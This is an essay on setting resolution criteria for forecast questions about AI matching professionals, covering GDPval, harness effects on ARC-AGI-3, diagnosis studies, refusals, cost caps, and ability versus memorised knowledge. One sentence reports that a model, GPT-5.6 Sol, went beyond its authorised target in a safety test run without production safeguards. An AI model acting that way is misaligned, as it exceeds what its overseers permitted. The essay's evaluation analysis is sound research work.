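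In the October 2025 paper, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. In the team's updated results, the top model won or tied roughly 74%.

That figure counts ties in the AI's favour, but an AI that only ties with a professional has not outperformed them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, shows wins alone by default on its GDPval page and offers wins plus ties as an alternative. The choice can change which side comes out ahead. A model with 40% wins, 15% ties and 45% losses scores 55% on wins plus ties, yet it loses more often than it wins.

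If all of the 74% were wins against random professionals, the model would be at the 74th percentile with no noise, or at about the 87th with the noise assumed above. If 14 of the 74 points were ties and each counted as half a win, the rate would be 67%, which would put the model at the 78th percentile with the same noise. But OpenAI's professionals had passed a selective hiring process, so matching them probably means performing above the median of their occupation, though nobody has measured how far above. The score is compatible with 90th percentile performance but doesn't establish it.

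The graders also add noise. Two experts who judged the same pair agreed 71% of the time, on a measure that gives half credit when only one of them calls a tie. If we ignore ties and assume each grader picks the better product with the same probability q, they agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Setting that equal to 0.71 gives q = 0.82. A model whose work was slightly better than the human's on every task would then win only about 82% of comparisons, so a question that required 90% on GDPval might stay open because of grader noise. The 82% is approximate because graders agree more often when the gap in quality is wide, and Patwardhan and colleagues found the highest agreement for the weakest models.

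The mix of tasks matters at least as much. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), a news report on the first results, gives Claude Opus 4.1 a win rate of 14% on tasks that produced plain text and 46% on tasks that produced a PDF. At those rates, a model would score about 43% on a test with nine PDF tasks for every plain-text task, and 30% on a test with equal numbers of each. Some of the difference comes from the occupations, because different jobs produce different kinds of file. But GDPval's mix wasn't chosen to match how workers divide their time. The 220 public tasks also touch only 208 of the 1,470 O\*NET tasks counted in the paper, or 14%. Because of this limited coverage, and because the benchmark leaves out work that involves talking to other people or needs a lot of tacit knowledge (know-how that people haven't written down), no score on it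 can show that an AI handles 90% of an occupation's tasks.

An average over 44 occupations is even weaker evidence about "every occupation". In the first results, the strongest models came close to parity with human professionals in government, retail and wholesale, but fell well short in some other sectors. Each occupation has only five public tasks, so one unusual task can change an occupation's score by up to 20 points.

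The newer figures don't include a human comparison. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), which announced an earlier family of models in July 2026, reported results on GDPval-AA instead. According to Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*, this version runs models on the 220 public tasks and turns blind comparisons between their outputs into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. OpenAI's table gives its GPT‑5.6 Sol 1,748, its older GPT‑5.5 1,494 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 1,760. Under the Elo formula, Sol's 254-point lead over GPT‑5.5 means it should win about 81% of their comparisons. The table has no rating for a human professional, so it ranks the models but doesn't show how any of them compares with an accountant. OpenAI's September results for Astra list no GDPval score. They include 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional workflows in 55 fields, also without a human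 score.

A version of GDPval that could place a model at a percentile among professionals would be expensive but feasible. The paper estimates that a public task takes a professional 404 minutes and costs $361 at median wages. Having 30 professionals do each of the 220 tasks would take about 44,000 hours and cost $2.4 million. Having an expert compare the model's work with each professional's, at $86 per comparison, would add almost $570,000. The actual cost would be higher because experienced people earn more than the median, and the test would still cover only five tasks per occupation. But a question writer who wants a 90th percentile standard for a few occupations could reasonably ask for a test of this kind.

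## Setting the conditions: tools, time, cost and help on each side

An accountant at the 90th percentile works with accounting software, a tax database and colleagues she can ask. Without them, she might do worse than an average accountant who has them. So a forecast question that sets the human standard as a percentile must also specify what tools and help each side may use, how long it has and how much it may spend.

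If neither side has tools, the comparison measures stored knowledge and unaided reasoning. This favours the AI, because a language model is trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, while professionals rely on knowing where to look things up.

Giving both sides identical tools can favour one side, because the comparison then measures skill with those particular tools. An accountant would be slow with a text-only command line, and an AI that works well there may be clumsy with menus and a mouse.

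If the AI and the professional each use their normal working tools, the comparison measures what an employer would get from each. It also favours whichever side has better tools. That is reasonable for a question about work, but a judge cannot tell how much of the AI's result comes from the model and how much from the software around it.

| Condition | No tools | Identical tools | Normal working tools |
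|---|---|---|---|
| Internet and reference works | Neither side | Both sides or neither | Whatever the job allows |
| Software | Only what is needed to give an answer | One named set | Each side's own |
| Colleagues, or other AIs | None | The same helper for both | Usual consultations; as many copies as the AI product runs |
| Time | Same limit | Same limit | The client's deadline |
| Attempts | One | Same number | One delivered product, after any number of drafts |
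| Money | Only the person's time and the model's run | Same budget | Each side's usual cost, up to a cap |

Even the same limits can affect an AI and a person differently. If an AI writes in ten minutes what takes a person a day, a one-day limit constrains only the person. Extra attempts are also much cheaper for an AI. If each independent attempt has a 30% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten is 97% (1 − 0.7¹⁰). A client benefits only if somebody can tell which attempt succeeded, so a sensible rule allows any number of private drafts but only one submission, which the AI must choose itself.

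Allowing both the AI and the professional their normal working tools is the best default for a question about AI doing jobs, because an employer would choose between them with those tools available. But a search engine may turn up the answers to the test, which is partly why Microsoft tested doctors without one.

### Doctors without reference works

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises. A doctor or an AI starts with two or three sentences about a patient, asks questions, orders tests and commits to one diagnosis. A language model uses the case file to supply answers and test results, and makes up plausible results for tests that the original article doesn't mention. Another model marks the diagnosis on a five-point scale. A 4 or 5 counts as correct,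 meaning that the diagnosis would lead to largely the same treatment as the true one.

The human baseline came from 21 physicians in the US and UK, 17 in primary care and four hospital generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience. The researchers told them not to use search engines, language models or other online medical sources. The physicians got 19.9% of their cases right on average, and the best got 41%. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, scored 79.9% in a lower-cost configuration and 85.5% in its most accurate one. The physicians saw only the 56 most recent cases, while the AI scores cover all 304. This didn't inflate the gap, since the AI systems tended to do better on those 56.

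In *AI vs doctors*, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) object to the restrictions. They argue that the study took away textbooks, imaging, colleagues and real-time feedback, which are core resources of modern medicine. They add that 21 generalists are too few to support broad conclusions about human diagnosis, and that the journal picks its cases because they are unusual.

Microsoft's researchers imposed the ban partly because the cases are online. A search could have led a physician straight to the answer, and some search engines show AI-written summaries that might have given hints. The researchers also wanted to measure the doctors' own ability. In *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, Microsoft's announcement of the results, King and Nori (2025) write that the restrictions allowed "a fair comparison to raw human performance". The researchers concede in the paper that doctors are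 normally free to use these resources, and call their human figures a first-order approximation.

The risk of leaked answers justifies blocking the journal, but not every reference work, since an offline library of textbooks would have kept the answers hidden. Wanting to measure "raw" performance is also a weaker reason for the ban than it sounds, because being unable to look things up handicaps a doctor much more than a model that has learned from a great deal of medical text.

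Still, textbooks alone would probably not have closed a 60-point gap. OpenAI's GPT-4o, by then an old model, scored 49.3% without Microsoft's added software, which was higher than the best physician's score. Time and expertise may matter more. The physicians had no time limit but were told to complete as many cases as they could, and they spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. In practice, a generalist would refer many of these patients to a specialist. Nori and colleagues ask whether such a system should be compared with one physician or with a hospital's whole team. Their results could help resolve a question about generalists working alone from memory, but not one about doctors working as they normally do.

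### One model, two harnesses

An AI's score can depend just as much on its harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Choosing a good harness is part of elicitation, which is testers' effort to bring out what a model can do.

In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI tests, ran GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two different harnesses (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. Astra's best score was 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter. The Provider Adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

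The two harnesses differ in what the model keeps between moves. Before each move, Astra produces private reasoning, which is working text it uses to reach a decision. The Standard harness keeps only the notes that Astra writes down. The Provider Adapter keeps the reasoning itself and uses OpenAI's "compaction", which summarises a conversation when it grows too long.

OpenAI had found the same effect with an earlier model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that GPT‑5.6 Sol had to interpret the game afresh at every move because the official harness discarded its reasoning. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and used compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

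*OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, points to the most striking comparison in ARC Prize's results. With reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than with maximum reasoning on the Standard harness. TNW also admits that its launch coverage set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8% without mentioning that the scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%.

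On these results, the question "Will any AI score 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026?" would resolve yes with one harness and stay open with the other. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness, arguing that it treats all companies' models alike, and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games on it. OpenAI argues that testers should use the same settings as its products.

OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but its argument is the better one for a question about what AI can do. Human testers remember what they were thinking one move ago, so a harness that lets the model do the same brings the two sides closer to equal conditions. ARC Prize also tried a harness that let Astra write and run code, which Astra used to build maze solvers and planning programs for individual games. The human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats that result as the combined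 performance of the model and its tools.

The resolution criteria could allow any harness that the developer offers to ordinary customers, provided nobody wrote any part of it specifically for the test's tasks. A question that ranks companies should name one harness for all of them.

### When professionals use AI themselves

Some tests now give professionals an AI assistant but limit what it may do. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) is a benchmark of "experimental research taste", the ability to design good experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. In each of its eight AI research tasks, a human expert or a model acts as the researcher and describes each experiment, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 writes and runs the code. The coding AI isn't told whether the researcher is a person or a model.

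Both sides get 40 hours on one high-end processor, within 120 hours of elapsed time. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and paid them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field beforehand. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best human attempt on each task became the baseline.

The score is a ratio of computing time, so a model that needs 10 hours to match an expert's 20-hour result scores 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), which is good evidence that it designs experiments more efficiently than these experts could without AI advice. But a researcher in 2026 can ask an AI what to try next, and the study didn't compare Opus 5.5 with researchers who do. Jaffe and Sherburn's rule against AI advice suits their purpose, because the results of an expert who handed the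 design work to a model would no longer measure human taste.

If a question runs for years and professionals may use the AI available at the time, the human standard rises as AI improves, and the question would measure the speed of progress more than the level of ability. Suppose an accountant always uses the previous year's model, and her own judgement adds 5 points to its score. Each new model beats her only if it scores more than 5 points higher than the previous one. If models improve by 4 points every year, they never beat her, even though after ten years they score 40 points higher than at the start.

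If the human professional may use the AI being tested, she can submit its work unchanged. The AI can then beat her only if she makes its work worse, as people sometimes do. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes an experiment in which Mahdi and colleagues gave almost 1,300 volunteers medical scenarios and randomly assigned them to consult a chatbot or use another method. The volunteers with chatbots did worse than the same chatbots did alone.

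Carvalho and colleagues, by contrast, write that the evidence consistently shows humans and AI together outperforming either alone. The volunteers in Mahdi's experiment were not doctors and used older models, so the result may not carry over to professionals. But it is reason enough not to assume that a person with AI always sets a higher standard than the AI alone. A question that uses AI-assisted professionals as its human reference needs a measurement of how well they perform.

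If professionals are not allowed to use AI, the standard doesn't change, but it eventually describes a kind of worker who no longer exists. By 2035, few accountants may ever have worked without AI. Testers who banned it would be measuring people without their usual tools, much as Microsoft did with the doctors, and some of the old skills might have faded.

### Freezing the human standard at 2025

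LEAP's definition compares the AI with professionals "based on 2025 performance", so later improvements in people's tools don't change the standard. But the definition, as the Forecasting Research Institute published it, doesn't specify whether 2025 performance includes work done with that year's AI tools.

The most natural reading is that "performance" includes work done with AI tools. The word suggests what professionals actually produced in 2025, and some of them used chatbots and coding assistants. It could also refer only to people's own skill, with 2025 just fixing which generation of workers counts. The difference could be large for programmers, who took up AI early, and small in occupations that hardly used it. It matters most to forecasters who expect AGI soon, because an AI that arrives in 2050 would presumably be far ahead of 2025 workers with or without AI tools.

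Freezing the standard also creates a measurement problem, since nobody in 2035 can test the professionals of 2025. When the question opens, its writer can collect finished work from a sample of professionals and record their tools, time and pay. Judges can later compare the AI's work with the stored work without knowing which is which. GDPval already includes finished work from experienced professionals, although those professionals are not a random sample of their occupations. Stored work goes out of date as tax law and software change, so the AI must do the task under the old rules. The work must also stay private, or developers may train later models on it.

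A frozen standard suits a long-running question about ability, because forecasters know from the start how good the AI has to be. It doesn't show whether employers will need people, because an employer in 2035 will be choosing between an AI and an accountant who has the tools of 2035. For a question about replacing labour, a better comparison is between the AI alone and a professional using that AI. If the professional doesn't improve the work, the employer gains nothing in quality by paying for one.

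### What counts as one AI

Metaculus requires a "unified" system, and LEAP specifies "a commercially available AI system", but modern products often combine several models or many copies of one. In Microsoft's study, MAI-DxO was a single language model playing five roles. One role kept a ranked list of likely diagnoses, another argued against the leading diagnosis, and a third vetoed expensive tests that would reveal little. The most accurate version ran several of these panels in parallel and used another panel to pick the final diagnosis.

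A workable rule counts a group of models as one system if a single request starts it, the models divide the work without human direction, and one price covers them all. A client would see such a group as one product. Under this rule, 400 specialised models behind one login could meet LEAP's definition. That works for a question about the labour market, since employers would get the same work whether one model or many did it. A question about generality should require the same underlying model in every occupation.

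The rule excludes adding up achievements from separate systems. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) gives an example from the debate over whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI. Within days of some prominent claims that it was, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra had produced the proof, and Astra then helped formalise and verify it. A judge assessing Astra shouldn't credit it with finding the proof.

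Human help during a run needs a limit as well. If an engineer restarts a stuck model, corrects its course or picks the best of ten drafts, the result reflects the engineer's work as well as the model's. But banning all contact would be too strict, because professionals ask their clients questions. The fair rule is to let both sides question the same source, which gives only the facts a client would know.

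Nori and colleagues built such a source for their study, a model that answered questions about the patient. It would report a test result to a doctor or an AI but would not interpret it or give hints. Physicians reviewed 508 of its responses, flagged eight as possible problems, and concluded that none had given away the diagnosis. Access to the employer's own documents needs a separate rule.

### Refusals and restricted releases

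Developers train models to decline some requests, so an AI may fail a task it has the skill to do. In TasteVal, two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, refused one of the eight tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn treated the refusals as missing data and scored both models on the other seven. When they rescored every model on those seven tasks, Opus 5.5's result changed only from 2.30 to 2.25.

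Whether refusals count as failures matters more when a question has a percentage threshold. An AI that succeeds at seven tasks and refuses the eighth scores 87.5% if refusals count as failures and 100% if they are left out. It would meet a 90% threshold only under the second rule.

Whether an AI counts as able to do work that its public version refuses depends on the purpose of the question. If the question is about ability, the AI counts as able when a credible tester has seen a version without the safeguards do the work. Under McCaslin and colleagues' reporting standard, developers should name the exact model version and the safety measures active during testing. Without those details, a reader can't tell a lack of skill from a refusal. Published results sometimes come from a version other than the one on sale. On its launch page for Astra, for instance, OpenAI reports how often the older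 GPT‑5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in a safety test "without production safeguards".

For a question about what customers can get, a refusal should count as a failure, since the client doesn't receive the work. LEAP's requirement of commercial availability suggests the same rule. But a company's safety policy could then keep the question from resolving, just as licensing law could. For example, some security analysts attack a client's network with the client's permission, and the public model might refuse to do this.

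Companies may also sell a less restricted version to approved customers. LEAP's wording does not make clear whether this version counts as "commercially available". A reasonable test is whether any business that passes a published check can buy the service at a published price. A version that the developer offers only to a few chosen partners would not qualify, and neither would an internal model.

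Staged releases make the date ambiguous too. OpenAI gave some organisations access to Astra on the day of the announcement and said paying ChatGPT users and developers would get it over the next few days. The delay was too short to matter for most questions, but it could be months for another model. The criteria should therefore specify which customers must have access before the system counts as available.

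### Counting the cost

LEAP caps inference cost, the cost of running the model, at five times the cost of equivalent human labour. Without a cap, a company could meet the definition with a system so expensive that nobody would use it. But whether a system meets the definition can depend on which costs are counted.

Suppose an accountant takes six hours, at $60 an hour, to prepare a set of accounts. The human cost is $360, so the cap is $1,800. According to the programmer Simon Willison, Astra costs developers $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. (A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.) An AI that rereads its files and notes at every step can use many input tokens. If one run uses 50 million input tokens and produces 6 million output tokens, it costs $500 + $300 = $800.

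If each run independently has a 50% chance of producing acceptable accounts, the client pays for two runs on average to get one acceptable set. Someone also has to check which runs failed. If an accountant spends two hours checking each set at $60 an hour, that adds 2 × 2 × $60 = $240.

| What counts | AI's cost | Human cost | Cap | Within the cap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One successful run | $800 | $360 | $1,800 | Yes |
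| All runs, including failures | $1,600 | $360 | $1,800 | Yes |
| All runs, plus checking the AI's work | $1,840 | $360 | $1,800 | No |
| All runs, plus checking on both sides | $1,840 | $480 | $2,400 | Yes |

The last row assumes that a colleague also spends two hours reviewing the accountant's own work. It is the fairest comparison because it counts everything an employer would pay for on each side. Read literally, LEAP's cap leaves out human checking, which isn't an inference cost.

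A cap on inference spending alone can leave out most of the cost. Running the model in Microsoft's study cost about $0.15 per case, but the most accurate version of MAI-DxO ordered $7,184 worth of medical tests and doctor's visits per case, compared with $2,963 for the physicians. A hospital would care far more about the extra $4,221 than about the price of running the model.

The human side of the ratio also needs a definition. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. For a closer parallel to an AI's running costs, it also calculated that the electricity equivalent of a tester's brain activity would cost 0.067 cents per game. Multiplied by five, these figures become $63.90 and about a third of a cent. "Equivalent human labor" surely means pay, but LEAP's wording fixes only performance at 2025 levels, leaving open whether to use pay from 2025 or from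 the year the AI appears.

A judge should be careful about ruling out an AI because one test of it was expensive. In preliminary experiments, Jaffe and Sherburn slightly changed how they stored and reused a model's input. This cut the cost of running the researcher model to about a fifth, with no difference in measured performance. The same saving would reduce the $1,600 in the accounting example to $320. The criteria should use the cheapest documented method that meets the performance standard.

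The opposite mistake is to treat a failure on a small budget as proof that the AI can't do the task. An average TasteVal run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, while an average expert run cost $9,123, including pay at $119 an hour. Five times the expert figure is about $45,600, or 160 times the cost of the model's run. Jaffe and Sherburn think that models could do significantly better with budgets closer to the experts', though their one direct test of extra spending was inconclusive. When they made an older model, Claude Opus 5.0, think for longer between experiments, its total cost rose by 53% and its score by an estimated 38%, but the confidence interval for the change in score ran from a 14% fall to a 118% rise.

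## Telling ability from knowledge

Even under fair conditions, a score is hard to interpret. An accountant who records a lease wrongly may not know the rule for leases, or may know it but apply it badly. If she records the lease correctly, she may have worked out the answer or remembered it from a practice exam with the same lease.

Suppose three systems each score 70% on a test of accounting rules, for different reasons. A tester has them retake the test with a rulebook, then answer new questions about the same rules without it.

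| What the system is like | Original test | With a rulebook | New questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons perfectly but knows only 70% of the rules | 70% | 100% | 70% |
| Knows every rule but applies it correctly 70% of the time | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Has memorised 70% of the answers and can't do the rest | 70% | 70% | 0% |

A firm with a good reference library could use the system that lacks some rules, but nobody could use the one that memorised answers. A judge who sees only the original scores can't tell the two apart. Real systems combine all three weaknesses, so the extra tests give only rough estimates of each.

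### Competence and performance

A system can also fail a task even though it has the skill and the facts. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence (what a person or system knows) from performance (what it does when tested). *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) argues that research comparing people with machines has mostly neglected this distinction.

Psychologists who study babies and animals distinguish between lacking an ability and failing to show it for some other reason. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall. But when researchers show them puppet shows in which an object floats, they stare at it for longer, as if surprised. They seem to know about falling and to drop toys because they have poor control of their hands. Similarly, a chimpanzee might fail to speak English only because it has the wrong vocal tract. Researchers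 therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it much more likely that he lacked the ability to learn language.

Firestone suggests three ways to make a comparison with a machine fair: limit the machine as people are limited, limit people as the machine is limited, or give each a version of the task that suits it. In one case, image-recognition programs labelled a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle", which seems less absurd given that they had to pick from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels too, the people agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict. But none of the three remedies explains why nine image-recognition networks of the time did little better than guessing when they had to say whether two shapes were the same, a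 task people find trivial.

A judge deciding a forecast question about ability should ask whether the AI still fails when the format changes. An AI that can't open an old spreadsheet file but does the accounts correctly from a newer one has the ability to do accounts. If the question is about replacing accountants, being unable to open the old file counts as a failure when clients send such files.

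Testers should examine human performance just as closely. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", which means scoring machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. Before dismissing an AI's tax return as pattern-matching, a tester should check whether accountants do more than that on a routine return.

Competence in Firestone's sense includes knowledge, so his distinction helps a judge to discount obstacles in the test but doesn't separate skill from facts.

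### Fluid and crystallised intelligence

Another distinction from psychology comes closer to what a question writer needs. In 1943 Raymond Cattell divided general intelligence into fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skills a person has learned. An accountant relies mostly on crystallised intelligence to prepare a standard tax return, but she needs more fluid intelligence to work out how a new law applies to a new kind of product.

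Cattell's idea grew into the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which sorts human mental abilities into broad groups. Hendrycks and colleagues took the ten areas of their AGI definition from this theory. They score general knowledge separately from "on-the-spot reasoning", which covers new problems that learned habits alone can't solve. Out of 10 points for each, GPT-4 earned 8 for knowledge and 0 for reasoning, while GPT-5, released two years later, earned 9 and 7. On a test that mixed the two, the score would have risen from 8 to 16 out of 20, and a system with 10 points for knowledge and 6 for reasoning would also have scored 16.

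A test of fluid intelligence can become a test of crystallised intelligence after publication. One of the reasoning tasks is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the test-taker has to infer a sorting rule from being told "right" or "wrong". Anyone who has read about the test knows that the rule will be colour, shape or number. GPT-5 had presumably read about it and still earned no points for this kind of task, so reading about a test isn't always enough to pass it.

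Search tools also make it harder to tell ability from knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues regard an AI's reliance on search as a workaround that hides weak memory. Burnell and colleagues similarly argue that a history test measures only the ability to search if the AI can use the internet. Both are right about memory, but an employer rarely cares whether an accountant remembered a tax rate or looked it up. A forecast question about work therefore doesn't need to separate memory from search, as long as the AI finds the right rate in time.

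A test of a person's knowledge is also evidence of their ability to learn. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have been able to learn it, and could probably have learned other things the same way. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, points out that this inference fails for machines. A chess program's skill may come from its programmers, or from far more practice than a person could fit into a lifetime. Likewise, someone who passes an accountancy exam after three years of study can probably learn next year's rules too, but an AI that passes the same exam may not be able to.

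### Skill and the practice behind it

Chollet, who created the first of the ARC-AGI tests, concluded that intelligence should mean efficiency in acquiring skill. His definition takes account of a system's priors (what it knows before it starts practising), its experience (the relevant information it gets from practice) and the generalisation difficulty of the task (how far the test goes beyond the practice). He argues that developers can "buy" almost any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or enough training data. A fair comparison goes as follows:

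1. Choose a range of tasks that both systems can learn.
2. Fix a level of skill that both can reach.
3. Check that both start with similar knowledge of the tasks.
4. Let each practise until it reaches the chosen level.
5. Compare how much experience each one needed. The system that needed less is more intelligent.

For example, two systems learn to sort a company's invoices into its own accounting codes by studying the same 200 worked examples. Both end up sorting 90% of new invoices correctly, but System A goes through the examples once, while System B has to go through them six times.

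Chollet's formula gives each system a score for each task, roughly

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience),

and then averages over tasks, with more weight on the valuable ones. He measures the last three quantities as shares of the information in the shortest computer program that could do the task well enough. Suppose both systems start with 20% of that information and one pass through the examples supplies another 30%. The remaining 50%, which covers invoices unlike any of the examples, is the generalisation difficulty. Chollet counts information again each time a system meets it without having absorbed it, so System B's experience is 6 × 0.3 = 1.8. Skill is the same for both, so it can be left out. System A scores 0.5/(0.2 + 0.3) = 1 and System B scores 0.5/(0.2 + 1.8) = 0.25. By this measure A is four times as intelligent on the task, although a test of finished skill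 shows a tie.

Suppose the developer of System C built the company's complete coding rules into it. System C then needs no practice, and its priors are 100%. Nothing on the test is new to it, so it scores 0/(1 + 0) = 0, although the company would probably still buy it.

OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, is a real example. It trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat some of the best human players. Within days of its public release, much weaker players had found ways to beat it reliably. Its results against champions were little evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar tactics.

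Chollet's measure is hard to apply to professional work. No general method exists for finding the shortest program that does a task, and Chollet calls it impractical to quantify prior knowledge fully. He therefore recommends comparing only systems with similar priors. That rules out most comparisons between a language model and an accountant, because the model was trained on textbooks on nearly every profession. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet, expresses doubt that anyone can measure generalisation at all.

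Chollet's own test, ARC, avoids the problem by using puzzles that need only the knowledge people seem to have from infancy, such as that objects persist and how to count a few of them. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims about AGI, objects that such a benchmark may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle. The objection is serious for a question about work. Chollet says a good benchmark should come with measurements of how well it predicts success on real-world tasks, and a question writer would need those measurements to use grid puzzles as a stand-in for accountancy.

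The cost of running a system also shows little about how much experience it needed, since years of earlier training can make it cheap to run. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the ARC tests, finds that systems with similar accuracy differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency, and presents this as support for Chollet's idea. But the figure comes from an analysis of cost and performance, so it doesn't measure experience.

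### What professionals know

ARC's designers could leave out nearly all learned knowledge, but nobody could do that with a test of accountancy. A question writer has to decide which knowledge to allow, and that depends partly on how an AI could get it.

Much of what an accountant knows is published in tax law, accounting standards and textbooks. An AI can learn this material and look up whatever it doesn't remember. Other knowledge is specific to the firm, such as what one client means by "the usual adjustment". It may be in the firm's files or only in people's heads.

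Tacit knowledge is harder to classify. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was that people can pick out a familiar face among thousands but can't say how. Machines don't always need the explanation either. Computers learned to recognise faces from labelled photographs, without anyone writing down the rules. An AI could learn some professional judgement in the same way, from thousands of finished cases.

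In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins divided tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational knowledge is what people could write down but don't, because they want to keep it secret, assume everyone knows it or don't realise that it matters. Somatic knowledge, such as how to balance on a bicycle, is in the body. Collective knowledge belongs to a community, and people get it by taking part. For example, riding a bicycle in traffic requires a sense of what local drivers expect from cyclists, which differs between cities and changes over time.

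| Knowledge | Accountant's example | From text? | From practice? | Only from membership? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public and written | How to depreciate a machine | Yes | Not needed | No |
| Unsaid (relational) | Which estimates auditors tend to query | Only if somebody writes it down | Yes, with feedback | No, though insiders hear it sooner |
| Bodily (somatic) | Counting stock by hand in a warehouse | No | Yes, with a body or a robot | No |
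| Held by a community (collective) | How cautious an estimate the profession now expects | In part, from what members write | In part | Possibly, for recent changes |
| Firm-specific | What a client means by "the usual adjustment" | Yes, if it is in the files | Yes, by working there | Only what nobody has recorded |

Success at a task can depend on knowledge that is left out of written descriptions. In the early 1970s Collins followed laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. None succeeded from written descriptions alone, and those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one. An AI that had read only the published papers would presumably have struggled too. It might have done better with laboratory emails and notebooks, because people explain more to colleagues than they put into papers.

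Bodily knowledge matters little for LEAP's definition, which leaves out physical tasks. Collective knowledge is the most disputed kind. Collins thought machines couldn't acquire it unless they took part in human society as people do. Language models are a partial counterexample, since they follow many unwritten conventions that they learned from an enormous record of people talking to each other. But that record stops when training ends. If auditors become stricter next spring, accountants will hear about it at work, while an AI will need a source that mentions it or somebody to tell it. So a question writer should test collective knowledge with recent cases rather than assume that AI can't acquire it.

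### Limits on training and practice

Some resolution criteria are meant to isolate ability by limiting what the AI may have seen. Metaculus question 3479, for example, allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data and less than 100 hours of play to learn *Montezuma's Revenge*. In Chollet's terms, the exam clause limits part of the system's priors and the game clause limits its experience. Both limits allow roughly as much preparation as a keen human might do.

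The exam clause is almost impossible to check. Companies rarely publish a full list of their training data, and a company that gathers text from the web may not know how many old SAT exams it has collected. When Ethan Mollick credited GPT-4 with passing the SAT test, nobody outside OpenAI could confirm that it met this condition. The developers' own statement can settle the question, so the judge ends up relying on the developers, who have the most to gain.

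A developer can follow the clause and still defeat its purpose. The clause permits training on other mathematics problems if they are "arguably distinct" from SAT exams, and commercial practice exams copy the real ones closely. The mathematics section had 58 questions in those years, so a developer could train on the 522 questions in nine real exams and add 580,000 more from 10,000 practice exams. Many of the practice questions would be the same problem with different numbers.

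The clause also addresses a doubt that few people still have. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics in 2025, including calculus, which is well beyond the SAT. If a leading model passed the other three tests, a dispute over old exam papers could keep the question open, and we would learn little about AI from it. An exam written after the model's training ended would settle the matter more easily, but someone would have to write it in the old style because the SAT has moved to a different, digital format.

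The 100-hour limit on the game is easier to enforce if an independent tester runs the learning phase. The limit is measured in hours of play at normal speed, so a developer can't get around it by speeding the game up, and 1,000 copies that share what they learn would have six minutes each. But it covers only this one game. The developer could first give the system thousands of years of play on very similar games, with the same ladders, keys and traps, and then spend 99 hours on *Montezuma's Revenge*. A language model may also have read complete guides to all 24 rooms, which wouldn't count toward the limit.

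A question writer could ban similar games and written guides from the training data, but would then have to define "similar" and check the data again. Human players have also played other games and may have read a guide, so a strict ban would hold the AI to a stricter standard than the people. A game that didn't exist when training ended would be a better test of learning. Neither side could have read about it, so a limit on hours of play would cover all of their experience with the game.

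### Private and newly written tests

A model's training data may contain test items or close copies of them, a problem called contamination. The usual defence is to keep the test secret. Burnell and colleagues recommend private test items and an independent audit of both the items and the results. The audit matters because outsiders can't notice bad questions in a secret test.

Testing a commercial model can expose private questions, because the tester usually has to send them to the developer's computers, and the developer may keep them. A test may therefore be safe only the first time, unless the developer agrees to delete the questions and somebody checks that it did. Even without seeing the questions, the developer can learn from repeated scores which changes to the model help on the test.

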